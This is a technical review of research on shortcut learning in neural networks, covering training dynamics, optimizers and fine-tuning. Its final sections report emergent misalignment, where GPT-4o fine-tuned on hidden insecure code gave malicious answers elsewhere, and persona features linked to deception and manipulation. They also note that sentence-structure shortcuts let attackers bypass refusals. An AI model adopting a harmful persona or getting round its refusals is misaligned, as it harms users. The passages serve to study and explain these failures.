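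Braun, Dominé and colleagues prove this for larger networks in *Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge* (2022). They call the task reversal learning and give the example of a class whose wrong labels were later corrected. The old solution lies exactly on a path that leads to a saddle point, where the gradient is zero although the loss is not at its minimum. In theory, the network stays there forever. In their simulations, small numerical errors pushed it off the path, and it learned the new task after a long delay. A one-layer network learned the reversed task without delay.

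The stall can occur even when only some labels flip. Braun and colleagues trained a network on a family tree of eight living things, each with its own set of features, and then swapped two neighbours in the tree, such as the two fish. The swap left nearly everything the network had learned true, but it counts as a reversal along one direction, and learning slowed drastically. When they gave the same items a new hierarchy based on colour, the network learned it no faster than one with random weights of similar size.

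Reversal works again if the two layers differ in strength. The difference b² − a² stays constant throughout training in the two-weight model. If we call it d, the general equation is

dS/dt = √(4S² + d²) × (ρ − S)

so S now crosses zero at a speed of |dρ|. Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, solve the matrix version of this problem and show that reversal always succeeds when the difference is not zero. Their plot of steps to convergence has a sharp peak where the layers are balanced. A large difference makes the learning curve exponential, as in a one-layer network.

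The next table applies the equation to a shortcut that starts at 0.9 and trains on data with ρ = −0.9.

| Difference between the layers (d) | Time to reach S = −0.45 | Time spent within 0.1 of zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | unlimited |
| 0.0001 | 11.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.01 | 6.2 | 4.1 |

Random starting weights of around 0.01 would give a difference of roughly 0.0001. A fresh network with these weights learns the reversed correlation in about 5 units, so having learned the old shortcut more than doubles the time.

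The stall is useful to someone who only wants to remove a shortcut, because it leaves more time to stop training. Two nearly balanced layers stay within 0.1 of zero about 46 times as long as the linear model with two features did on reversed data. Counting on this in practice would be unwise, since Braun and colleagues found that the layers of nonlinear networks quickly become unbalanced. Their proofs also assume that the components of the input are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which isn't true of real images.

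### When more training makes reversal faster

Psychologists have reported the opposite effect in animals, which sometimes learn a reversed task in fewer trials if they kept practising the original task after mastering it. Researchers have debated since the 1960s whether this "overtraining reversal effect" holds across species and tasks.

In *Do Mice Grok?*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation based on neural networks. They reanalysed recordings from four mice that had learned to pick out one mixture of three odours from hundreds of others. The mice mastered the task in 8 days and then practised for 18 more. Their behaviour hardly changed during the extra practice, but neural activity in a smell-processing area separated the target from the other mixtures more and more clearly. The trends are noisy because only about 15 neurons were recorded per mouse per day.

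A network with one hidden layer behaved similarly when Kumar and colleagues trained it to separate one target odour from 200 others. Its training loss levelled off at a low value by about epoch 1,000, but its accuracy on harder, unseen odours rose abruptly at some point in the following 8,000 epochs. Cross-entropy loss is never zero, even on correct answers, so training kept improving the features. If a shortcut develops in the same way, its feature could keep getting stronger long after accuracy stops changing.

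To test reversal, Kumar and colleagues flipped every label and retrained only the network's last layer. The trained network learned the flipped task quickly, while a network with random features could not reach a low error. This result is weaker than the animal effect because it compares a trained network with an untrained one, not a long training run with a short one. The mice also never faced a reversal. The researchers extend their result to the overtraining effect by analogy, arguing that extra practice improves features in the same way as initial training.

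The two-weight model can make the missing comparison, and it also explains why this result seems to contradict the stall. If a is frozen and only b trains, then

dS/dt = a²(ρ − S)

When only one weight trains, a fully trained shortcut reverses faster than one that stopped halfway, although it has further to go. The fully trained shortcut has a² = 0.9 and takes 1.5 units to go from S = 0.9 to −0.45, while the half-trained one has a² = 0.45 and takes 2.4 units to go from S = 0.45 to −0.45. When both weights train, with a difference of 0.0001 between the layers, this advantage disappears, and the fully trained shortcut takes 11.3 units compared with 11.0 for the half-trained one.

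Whether a stronger spurious feature speeds up or slows down reversal depends on which layers are trained. When the features are frozen and only the last layer is trained, a stronger feature speeds up reversal because it gives that layer a larger gradient. When the whole network is trained, a stronger feature slows reversal because the first layer has to unlearn the feature and then relearn it with the opposite sign.

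### Whether early training does lasting damage

Even if a shortcut disappears as quickly as expected, having learned it might leave the network worse at learning the core feature. This does not happen in the deep linear networks studied by Braun and colleagues. As long as training avoids the stall, these networks end up with the same outputs and the same internal similarities between inputs, whatever equally balanced weights they started from. Experiments on nonlinear networks are less reassuring.

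In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (2019), Achille, Rovere and Soatto simulated a childhood cataract by training a convolutional network on blurred CIFAR-10 photographs, then switching to sharp ones for another 160 epochs. A network that saw only sharp images had a test error of about 6%. Networks that started with 140 or more epochs of blur still had an error of around 18% after training on the sharp images. Blur did the most harm early in training, and a short period of it late in training did very little. Turning the images upside down caused no lasting damage, presumably because upside-down photographs still contain the same edges and textures.

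A perfectly correlated shortcut might act like blur, because it removes the need to learn fine detail. The two-picture experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues is consistent with this, since networks trained with ρ = 1 learned poor features for telling cars from trucks. But the researchers refitted only the last layer, so they did not test whether training the whole network further would have repaired the features.

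Ash and Adams (2020), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, found that earlier training can lower accuracy on new images even when the data has no defect. They trained a ResNet-18 on half of CIFAR-10, then continued on the full dataset, and compared it with a network trained on the full dataset from random weights. Both fitted the training images, but the pretrained network reached about 74% on new images and the other about 78%. The gap shrank or vanished when they multiplied the old weights by a number below 1 and added a little noise before continuing. In the two-weight model, this treatment would also help remove a shortcut, because halving both weights cuts S to a quarter and the noise makes the layers unequal, which prevents the stall.

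In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained one network on thousands of tasks in sequence, each of which was to separate two classes of ImageNet photographs. Its accuracy fell from as high as 89% on early tasks to 77% by the 2,000th, about the same as a linear network. These scores are for the current task, so the drop reflects a loss of the ability to learn rather than forgetting of old tasks. Reinitialising a small number of rarely used units at a time prevented the decline.

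Later work has narrowed down when such damage occurs. In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2024) found that critical periods depend on the network's depth and the structure of the data. Pretraining on some tasks also harmed later ones, and the amount of harm depended on how long pretraining lasted. This does not necessarily contradict Braun and colleagues, whose guarantee covers balanced weights and training to convergence. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer and colleagues (2025) gave two versions of the one-billion-parameter language model OLMo the same instruction tuning. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% worse on several benchmarks than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They attribute this to the weights becoming more sensitive to any change as pretraining continues.

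None of these experiments contained a spurious correlation, so they apply to shortcuts only by analogy. If the analogy holds, when a network learns a shortcut should matter more than how long it trains on it. Fine-tuning begins after pretraining has built the network's basic features, so a shortcut learned then would resemble the late blur, which was harmless. A shortcut present from the first steps of pretraining would be harder to remove.

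What a network learns early is not always hard to remove. In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on pairs of tasks, one after the other, in both orders. Each round lasted 100 steps with 16 examples per step. One pair consisted of BBQ, a test of social bias in answering questions, and ARC, a set of school science questions. Training on ARC after BBQ cut BBQ accuracy from 98% to 55%, while training on BBQ after ARC cut ARC accuracy by one point.

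All nine of their pairs showed the same lopsidedness, with the safety or bias task losing more than the task that tests knowledge or reasoning. One set of common-sense questions did lose 17 points after training on BBQ, but BBQ lost 47 points when the order was swapped. Ung and colleagues relate the losses to sharpness, meaning how steeply the loss on the first task rises when the weights move away from where training left them. For small moves, the damage is at most

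½ × sharpness × (distance the weights move)²

and in a regression over their tasks, sharpness accounted for 85% of the variation in forgetting. By this reasoning, a shortcut is easy to dislodge if a small change in the weights breaks it, however early the network learned it. The experiment concerns forgetting of whole tasks, though, and the researchers did not test a shortcut in this way.

### Repeated shifts

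Developers may fine-tune a deployed system many times as its data change. Researchers disagree about whether this gradually removes the system's shortcuts or only updates them to fit the new data.

On the optimistic view, a network that relies on a misleading feature will fail when conditions change, and further training on those failures will teach it the core feature, which determines the answer. Each shift exposes another false cue, and only the core feature keeps working. Supporters also argue that a rule that holds everywhere summarizes varied data more compactly than a long list of local cues, so large networks trained on enough data should come to learn that rule. Last-layer retraining suggests that many networks already contain the core feature and only need further training to rely on it.

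Sceptics reply that fine-tuning rewards a network for using whatever predicts the label in the current data. If the new data have their own spurious correlation, the network can recover its accuracy by learning that one. Its test scores are then high until the next shift, when it fails again, perhaps badly if conditions change faster than anyone can retrain it. Some sceptics expect better results from systems that act in the world while they learn, because acting can reveal that changing a cue does not change the outcome, but they do not know whether this would be enough.

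In the linear model with two features, each side is right about a different kind of shift. Suppose first that a single spurious feature keeps reversing, with ρ alternating between 0.9 and −0.9. After every reversal the network learns the opposite shortcut within a few units, as the sceptics expect. But immediately after a reversal the old shortcut is wrong for most examples, and the resulting errors also increase C. C takes about 1,220 units to reach 0.9 if the correlation never changes, about 1,130 with a reversal every 100 units, 660 with one every 10, and 250 with one every unit. Frequent reversals therefore help the network learn the core feature, and as C grows, each new shortcut is weaker than the last.

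Now suppose that the correlation moves to a new feature every 100 units, and that the previous feature vanishes from the data. The first shortcut reaches 0.74 by the end of its round, the second 0.61, the fifth 0.34 and the tenth 0.13. Each shortcut then stays at the level it reached, because no later example contradicts it. An engineer who measures reliance only on the current feature would see steady progress and miss the older shortcuts. By the end of the tenth round, C is 0.86, enough to outweigh any one of them. But if the first two features came back together and both pointed to the wrong label, they would contribute 1.35, and the network would get the answer wrong.

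The model leaves out two effects, one that would make removal harder in later rounds and one that would make it easier. In the model, the network learns as easily in the tenth round as in the first, but Dohare and colleagues' results cast doubt on this for very long sequences of tasks. The model also treats every spurious feature as separate, whereas the fine-tuning experiments on SpuriVerse suggest that training a network to handle some misleading features can help it handle others, while somewhat lowering its accuracy on ordinary questions. To settle the dispute for real networks, researchers would need to test the network after each round on the features from all the earlier rounds, singly and in combination.

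## How learning rate, batch size and optimizer change both speeds

In the linear model, time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Doubling the learning rate therefore halves the number of steps that installation and removal each take and leaves their ratio unchanged, unless the learning rate is so high that training becomes unstable. With squared loss and fresh random batches, batch size doesn't change the average path of S and C.

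In real networks, large or noisy steps don't average out, because under cross-entropy a step that overshoots has different consequences from one that falls short. Deep networks can also fit the same training data with many different rules. Learning rate, batch size and optimizer therefore affect which feature a network ends up using as well as how soon it uses it.

### Larger learning rates

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, trained image classifiers at many learning rates on data with a spurious feature. The feature is the colour of the digit in Colored MNIST, a second digit beside the first in Double MNIST, a digit attached to a photograph in MNIST-CIFAR, and a distortion of the image in Corrupted CIFAR-10. In the runs on these datasets shown below, 2.5% to 10% of the training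 images were counterexamples to the spurious correlation.

The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy within each range of learning rates. The CelebA figures are worst-group accuracies, and the others are accuracies on test images where the spurious feature is unrelated to the label.

| Dataset | Network | Learning rates | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Fully connected | 0.001 to 0.5 | 72.7% | 76.1% |
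| Colored MNIST | ResNet-18 | 0.001 to 0.25 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Colored MNIST | ResNet-50 | 0.001 to 0.1 | 55.7% | 86.4% |
| Double MNIST | ResNet-50 | 0.001 to 0.1 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | ResNet-18 | 0.001 to 0.25 | 26.2% | 47.5% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 0.001 to 0.5 | 35.2% | 47.8% |
| CelebA | Swin Transformer, pretrained | 0.0000001 to 0.0001 | 40.9% | 48.2% |

Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate, by a lot for the ResNets and a little for the fully connected network. The only pretrained network in the table, a vision model called Swin Transformer, gained seven points but still misclassified more than half of its worst group. Its run is the closest to ordinary fine-tuning, so the ResNets' larger gains may not carry over to fine-tuning.

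The runs at low learning rates were not simply unfinished. The networks that started from random weights trained until they classified every training image correctly, and when Barsbey and colleagues continued some runs until the loss fell below 0.00001, test accuracy hardly changed. The first steps seem to matter most. On ordinary CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 got nearly the full benefit of a learning rate of 0.1 even if the rate dropped to 0.001 by step 1,000, which is only two epochs. (That dataset has no planted spurious feature, but Barsbey and colleagues argue that part of the benefit comes from hidden ones such as backgrounds.)

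In their explanation, the network learns the shortcut first, as it usually does. Large steps make its weights and outputs grow quickly, so it soon becomes confidently wrong about the counterexamples, which then dominate the loss. Suppose 2.5% of the examples are counterexamples and the network uses only the shortcut. The counterexamples account for 30% of the loss at S = 2 and 98% at S = 6. Training with very small steps would never reach S = 6, because the gradients from the two groups cancel at S = 3.7. A large step can overshoot that point, and at S = 6 the gradient from the counterexamples, which weakens the shortcut, is ten times as large as the opposing gradient from the ordinary examples.

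This arithmetic explains how the shortcut weakens better than it explains how the core feature grows. A counterexample's push can't exceed 1, however wrong the network is about it. In the same worked example, the total push on the core feature is 0.049 at the balance point and 0.027 at S = 6. Barsbey and colleagues prove that the gradient on the spurious part of an idealized network eventually becomes much larger than the gradient on the core part, but they assume that the core part has already settled.

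Barsbey and colleagues also looked for the effect in individual neurons. In a ResNet-18 trained on Colored MNIST at a learning rate of 0.1, nearly all the neurons that responded more to the digit than to colour after about ten steps still did so at the end, while those that responded more to colour often switched. Qiu and colleagues saw almost no such switching in their Boolean networks, so the permanence of spurious neurons may depend on the learning rate. In a smaller network, a neuron's sensitivity to colour built up until a large update reduced it, which Barsbey and colleagues call a reset. They presume that counterexamples caused these updates. Across runs, final accuracy correlated strongly with the peak share of the loss that came from counterexamples, but a large learning rate could raise both without one causing the other.

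Another explanation is based on margins, or how far the output for the right label exceeds the others. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Don't blame Dataset Shift!* that gradient descent uses a shortcut even when the core feature is sufficient because the shortcut widens the margin on most examples. They suggest that large learning rates help by making margins more even. If so, the ratio between the average losses of counterexamples and ordinary examples should be closer to 1 at high learning rates, but Barsbey and colleagues found that it was closer to 1 at low learning rates on Colored MNIST and Double MNIST.

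### Smaller batches

Mirzaie, Alipanah and colleagues (2026) report in *Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning* that smaller batches also reduce reliance on shortcuts. Full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole training set at every step, did not reduce this reliance and could even increase it. They attribute the difference to implicit regularization, a preference for certain solutions that comes from the training procedure and not from any term in the loss.

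Gradient descent with small but finite steps approximately follows gradient flow on the original loss plus a small penalty. For full-batch training, the penalty is η/4 times the squared norm of the gradient, where η is the learning rate. With random batches, the penalty also includes η/4 times the variance of the gradient from batch to batch. Smaller batches have more variable gradients, so they increase the penalty.

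Mirzaie and colleagues prove their result for a linear classifier with two features. An online summary, Papernotes' *Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning*, lists the assumptions. The core feature always equals the label. The spurious feature is larger by a factor B and has the wrong sign in a share λ of the examples. The loss is e raised to minus the output for the right label, and the proof ignores terms in η², where η is the learning rate. If λ is below one third and both B and the dataset are large, full-batch training increases the weight on the spurious feature in proportion to η. Random batches push that weight down in proportion to Bη/b, where b is the batch size, so it falls if b is small enough compared with B.

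The variance penalty can be written in terms of C and S, again with k and q for the squared sizes of the core and spurious features:

η × λ(1 − λ)/b × e^(−2C) × (q cosh² S + k sinh² S)

Both cosh² S and sinh² S grow as S moves away from zero in either direction, so the penalty pulls S towards zero and favours a larger C. If k = q = 1, a model with S = 2 and C = 0 has a penalty about 1,500 times as large as one with C = 2 and S = 0. This happens because ordinary examples and counterexamples push a shortcut in opposite directions, so its gradient varies with the number of counterexamples in the batch. Without counterexamples, λ is 0 and the penalty vanishes, so small batches don't help in this way.

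Papernotes also gives results for real networks, with 5% counterexamples. Each figure is the worst-group accuracy at the best of six learning rates.

| Batch size | Colored MNIST | Digit and photograph | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 67.5% | 59.3% | 79.7% | 46.0% |
| 16 | 68.4% | 56.3% | 77.7% | 51.9% |
| 32 | 68.0% | 49.4% | 73.2% | 45.3% |
| 64 | 67.5% | 51.9% | 67.9% | 40.5% |
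| 128 | 66.0% | 50.0% | 70.4% | 44.3% |
| 256 | 64.7% | 43.4% | 68.2% | 45.0% |

Reducing the batch size from 256 to 8 raised worst-group accuracy by 11.5 points on Waterbirds but by only one point on CelebA, where batches of 16 worked best. Part of the improvement may come from the smaller batches giving 32 times as many updates per epoch. With BERT at a fixed learning rate, the same reduction raised worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI by less than two points.

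Barsbey and colleagues' results suggest that batch size also matters. On Colored MNIST, reducing the batch size of a ResNet-18 from 100 to about 3 gave accuracies from 68.4% to 90.3%, almost as wide a range as the learning rate gave. Momentum (which carries part of each update over into the next) and penalties on large weights also reached about 90% at their best settings, so most of this benefit can be had in several ways. *The Silent Helper* reports that stronger implicit regularization improves worst-group accuracy by more than the improvement in general accuracy would explain. *On the Potential of the Four-Point Model* finds, in a model like that of Mirzaie and colleagues, that small batches speed up learning of the core feature.

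*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives an intuitive explanation of how a large learning rate can weaken a spurious correlation. Suppose a few dog photographs show huskies in snow and no other animal appears in snow. Batches without a husky in snow do nothing to strengthen the link between snow and "dog", and with a large learning rate they repeatedly move the weights away from it. This explanation applies to rare spurious features, unlike those in Waterbirds, where almost every batch contains birds on their usual backgrounds. Even for rare features, it requires snow to share weights with other features, because a batch without snow leaves a separate snow weight unchanged.

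LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that SGD learns a linear shortcut before XOR when the learning rate is small and the batches are large. The variance penalty is weak under those conditions, so their theorem doesn't contradict these results.

Batch noise may also help remove the first-layer weights that a shortcut leaves behind. *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect* (Beneventano, Pinto and Poggio, 2024) shows that mini-batch SGD shrinks the first-layer weights on irrelevant inputs to zero, with an effect proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size (η/b). Full-batch training needs an explicit penalty to do the same. The result concerns irrelevant inputs in general, but a spurious feature becomes irrelevant when the data are balanced.

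The two-weight model gives a rough estimate of how long this takes. Batch noise adds an exponential decay of S during training on balanced data, while the model still makes large errors. The time constant is about b/η² steps in a typical run, although individual runs vary widely. With a batch size b of 16, that is 160,000 steps at a learning rate η of 0.01 and 1,600 steps at 0.1. Raising the learning rate tenfold would therefore erase the source of the savings about a hundred times as fast, but it would speed up the initial fall in S only tenfold.

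### Adam and SGD

Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. Weights with small gradients then move almost as fast as weights with large ones. In the main example of the linear model, S initially grows 90 times as fast as C under gradient descent. If Adam moved both weights at the same speed, S would grow only ten times as fast, because its feature is ten times as large. The correlation strength would no longer affect the initial speed.

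Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Rich and the Simple* that Adam is less prone to simplicity bias than gradient descent. They prove a version of this for a two-layer network that separates three clusters of points. Gradient descent learns a straight boundary that uses one coordinate, while a simplified Adam, which uses only the sign of each gradient, learns a bent boundary that uses both. The proof uses a simplified loss and fixes the output weights. In simulations with the usual loss, Adam was more accurate by less than one percentage point.

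The difference was larger on Boolean data like that introduced by Qiu and colleagues, where the spurious feature matched the label in 90% of examples. Vasudeva and colleagues tuned the learning rate for both optimizers. The decoded core correlation was 0.87 with Adam and 0.51 with SGD, while the decoded spurious correlation was 0.36 with Adam and 0.78 with SGD. During training, SGD learned the spurious feature early and kept it, whereas Adam quickly lost much of it. The gaps were smaller with different starting weights, which gave core correlations of 0.84 with Adam and 0.75 with SGD, and spurious correlations of 0.42 with Adam and 0.54 with SGD.

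Their image experiments are less convincing. On images that combine a digit with a car or truck, a ResNet-18 reached a worst-group accuracy of 14.2% with Adam and 0.8% with SGD. But SGD started at a learning rate of 0.001, the lowest that Barsbey and colleagues tested on similar images, and a higher rate might have closed much of the gap. With pretrained networks, Adam scored 73.4% and SGD 72.0% on Waterbirds, and 68.2% and 67.6% on CelebA. These differences are smaller than the error bars, even though the researchers tried several settings for Adam and only one for SGD.

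Adam had a bigger advantage with BERT. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy was 67.2% with Adam and 54.4% with SGD. On CivilComments, it was 69.6% with Adam and 43.7% with SGD, but SGD's average accuracy was also 11 points lower, so it may simply have trained the network badly. Average accuracy on MultiNLI differed by less than two points, so the worst-group gap there is better evidence that reliance on the shortcut differed.

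Yang and colleagues instead found Adam slightly more susceptible than SGD in their experiments with rare patterns. The two sets of experiments differ in almost every relevant respect.

| | Boolean experiment of Vasudeva and colleagues | Rare patterns of Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Where the spurious feature appears | Every example | 3 or 10 training images |
| Counterexamples | 10% of examples | None |
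| Feature with the weaker or rarer gradient | Core | Spurious |
| Measure | Decodability of both features | Change in output when the pattern is added |

Both results could follow from the way Adam rescales gradients, so they need not conflict. Suppose a weight gets a gradient of constant size, but only in a fraction f of batches. Its average gradient is proportional to f and its root-mean-square gradient to √f. Adam divides the average by the root-mean-square, so the weight moves at a speed proportional to √f, while under SGD the speed is proportional to f. With 3 marked images among 60,000 and batches of 128, f is about 0.0064 and √f about 0.08. Relative to a feature that gets the same gradient in every batch, the rare pattern would then be learned about twelve times faster under Adam than under SGD. Adam helps whichever feature has the weaker or rarer gradient, which can be the core feature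 or a rare spurious one.

### How much of the network trains

Fine-tuning also requires choosing how much of the pretrained network to change. The main studies of this choice measure accuracy on unfamiliar data or the loss of earlier abilities, not reliance on a planted spurious feature, so they provide only indirect evidence about shortcuts.

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Ananya Kumar and colleagues, 2022) showed that fine-tuning can damage good features when the new final layer starts with random weights, as it usually does. For example, if a pretrained feature has strength 1 and the random final weight is −0.5, the output is −0.5. If the correct output is 1, the error is 1.5. With squared loss and a learning rate of 0.1, one step raises the final weight to −0.35 but also weakens the feature to 0.925. If training had first fitted the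 final weight to 1 with the feature frozen, the error would be zero and later training would leave the feature unchanged.

Across ten datasets, fine-tuning the whole network was about 2 percentage points more accurate than fitting only the final layer on test data similar to the training data, but 7 points less accurate on shifted data, such as sketches instead of photographs. Fitting the final layer first and then training everything beat ordinary fine-tuning on both kinds of data. This order protects pretrained features but does not prevent a shortcut, because a final layer fitted to correlated data can use the spurious feature from the start. The result also suggests why pretrained networks may not benefit from the very large learning rates that help networks trained from scratch, since large early steps can do more damage to useful features.

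Low-rank adapters limit the change more directly. LoRA (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes the original weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 weights, 0.4% of the original 16.8 million. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Biderman and colleagues trained language models on programming and mathematics. At common low ranks, LoRA learned the new material less well than full fine-tuning but kept more of the models' other abilities.

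A low-rank adapter can still learn a shortcut. A rank-1 adapter responds to one direction in the activations and changes the output along one direction, which is enough to connect an existing background feature to a label. The low rank could even favour the shortcut if the core feature requires a new combination of inputs. Shortcuts learned by a LoRA adapter are trivial to remove if the adapter is stored separately, because deleting it restores the original network exactly, including any shortcuts from pretraining.

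The choice of training signal can also limit how much fine-tuning changes a model. In supervised fine-tuning, a language model learns to imitate supplied answers. In on-policy reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers, and training reinforces those that earn a reward. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning for the same performance on a new task. The best predictor of forgetting in the study was the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on the new task, which measures how much their answer probabilities differ.

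Suppose a model gives a correct answer A with probability 0.4, another correct answer B with probability 0.1, and wrong answers the rest of the time. Reinforcing its correct answers in proportion to their current probabilities leads to 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, a KL divergence of 0.69 from the original model. Training it to imitate a dataset that always gives B also makes it always right, but the divergence is 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that on-policy training tends towards solutions closer to the original model because it samples from the answers the model already gives. In a small experiment with handwritten digits, supervised training on answers chosen to minimise the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the divergence seems to matter more than the training method.

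Staying close to the original model would tend to preserve a core feature from pretraining, which makes a later shortcut easier to remove. But if the original model already has a shortcut that the rewards do not penalise, the solution to the new task closest to that model would probably keep the shortcut.

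## What has been measured in fine-tuned language models

In most of the experiments so far, the spurious feature is part of the input, such as water behind a bird. A language model can also pick up a spurious feature from the answers it trains on. If the correct answers in a dataset often mention a year or share a sarcastic tone, the model may start to produce years or sarcasm. Researchers measure reliance on such a feature by checking whether it appears in answers where it does not belong, or whether accuracy falls, because changing the input alone cannot measure it.

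### Three ways to fine-tune

In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted patterns in the training data of Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters and compared supervised fine-tuning with two other methods. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) uses single answers, each marked as good or bad.

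Either 10% or 90% of the training examples contained the pattern. If half of all answers are correct and only correct ones can mention a date, ρ is about 0.23 at 10% and 0.90 at 90%. Each cell below gives accuracy at 10% and then at 90%, averaged over the three model sizes.

| Planted pattern | Supervised | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: correct solutions contain a certain word | 55.1%, 56.7% | 77.5%, 78.1% | 80.2%, 80.7% |
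| Maths: correct answers lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8%, 64.3% | 78.7%, 77.9% | 80.0%, 75.1% |
| Questions on a text: correct answers contain a date | 39.9%, 42.3% | 31.1%, 30.2% | 30.4%, 31.7% |
| Questions on a text: answers come from its last 70% | 43.9%, 32.0% | 30.5%, 30.1% | 30.2%, 29.0% |
| Questions on a text: the chosen answer is "no answer" | 46.5%, 10.8% | 30.9%, 28.4% | 30.7%, 20.0% |

An extra word or date barely lowered scores. But a model can add a needless date to a correct answer and still be correct, so these scores do not show whether the models learned the habit. Scores fell most with a pattern that replaces the answer altogether, and larger size did not prevent the drop. With supervised fine-tuning, the 70-billion-parameter model fell from 47.2% to 7.0% and the 3-billion-parameter model from 44.2% to 12.2%.

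DPO looks the most robust, but it also trained the models the least. Supervised fine-tuning ran for three epochs at a learning rate of 0.00002, and DPO for one epoch at 0.000003. For the same number of examples, the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps is 20 times as large for supervised fine-tuning. DPO may therefore install shortcuts more slowly rather than avoid them better. Shuieh and colleagues tested only the finished models, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

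### Sentence structure as a clue to the subject

Language models can also link the grammar of a question to its topic. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025), Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 examples built from facts in Wikipedia. Each kind of fact, such as a person's occupation or a film's genre, had its own sentence structure, a fixed sequence of parts of speech, and the data contained no counterexamples to this pairing.

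The table gives accuracy for the versions of the models that had already learned to follow instructions.

| Wording of the test question | 1B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 93% | 92% | 94% |
| Same structure, key words replaced by opposites | 90% | 90% | 93% |
| Paraphrase with a new structure | 53% | 75% | 84% |
| Structure from another subject area | 42% | 51% | 40% |

The models gave the expected answer almost as often when the question no longer made sense as when it did. For example, they answered "France" to "Where is Paris undefined?"

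Accuracy fell by 41 to 54 points when the structure came from another subject area. In the smallest model, most of this drop may reflect difficulty with any unfamiliar wording, because an ordinary paraphrase lowered accuracy by 40 points. In the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters, a paraphrase lowered accuracy by 10 points and a structure from another subject area lowered it by 54. The evidence that the model had learned a link between structure and subject is therefore strongest at that size, and the problem does not seem to go away as models get larger.

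Shaib and colleagues also found signs of such links in models they had not fine-tuned. On a tweet sentiment test, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 85% when the instructions were reworded but kept their usual structure, and 48% when they used a structure from another task. They report that attackers can use these links to bypass a model's refusals.

The experiment measured the model only at the end of fine-tuning. When two features always occur together, fine-tuned language models tend to rely on the more prominent one, much as image classifiers do.

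### A harmful persona as a spurious feature

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of undisclosed size, to write code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) explains the broad misalignment that follows training on insecure code as shortcut learning. The prompts that generated the training code asked for subtle, hidden flaws of the kind a malicious programmer might write. Every example therefore taught the model both to write insecure code and to act as someone who wants to do harm. When Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as educational material, the broad misalignment did not appear.

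On this account, a model's answers are a mixture of the answers that different personas would give:

P(answer | question) = sum over personas of P(persona | question) × P(answer | question, persona)

Fine-tuning raises the probability of the harmful persona for every question, including those unlike anything in the training data. Suppose a model answers cooking questions in the harmful persona 0.1% of the time, and 80% of those answers are harmful. If fine-tuning raises the 0.1% to 5%, the share of harmful answers rises from 0.08% to 4%, although the model has learned nothing new about cooking.

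This fits the usual meaning of a spurious correlation only loosely. Every fine-tuning example has the persona, and ρ is undefined when one variable never varies. The link between insecure code and malice is apparent only in comparison with the pretraining data, which also contains insecure code written by careless programmers and students.

The explanation also assumes that the persona existed before fine-tuning. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this in four open-weight models. Fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened internal features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm. Artificially strengthening single features in aligned models produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting them in misaligned models returned the rate to nearly normal.

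Vetter and colleagues traced these features to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on the documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on instructions and responses derived from the same content did. A model may need training examples in which it answers as the persona before it adopts the persona generally.

### Why a surprising feature could dominate

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that a spurious feature produces large gradients because the pretrained model does not expect it. They split the loss into two parts:

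loss ≈ −log P(task) − log P(persona | task)

The model can already write code, so the first part is moderate. The second is large because the model assigns a low probability to malice in a coding answer, and safety training has made the persona even less likely.

A low initial probability would not by itself give the persona much of an advantage over the task. Under cross-entropy, the gradient on the correct token's logit has magnitude one minus the token's probability. If the model assigns probability 0.5 to a task token and 0.001 to a persona token, the gradients are 0.5 and 0.999, so the persona's is only about twice as large.

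The argument also relies on the persona pushing the weights in the same direction in every example, while the task consists of many separate skills. If the task's push is spread evenly over 16 perpendicular directions, each gets a quarter of its length, or 0.125. The persona's push is then eight times as large as the task's push along any one of them.

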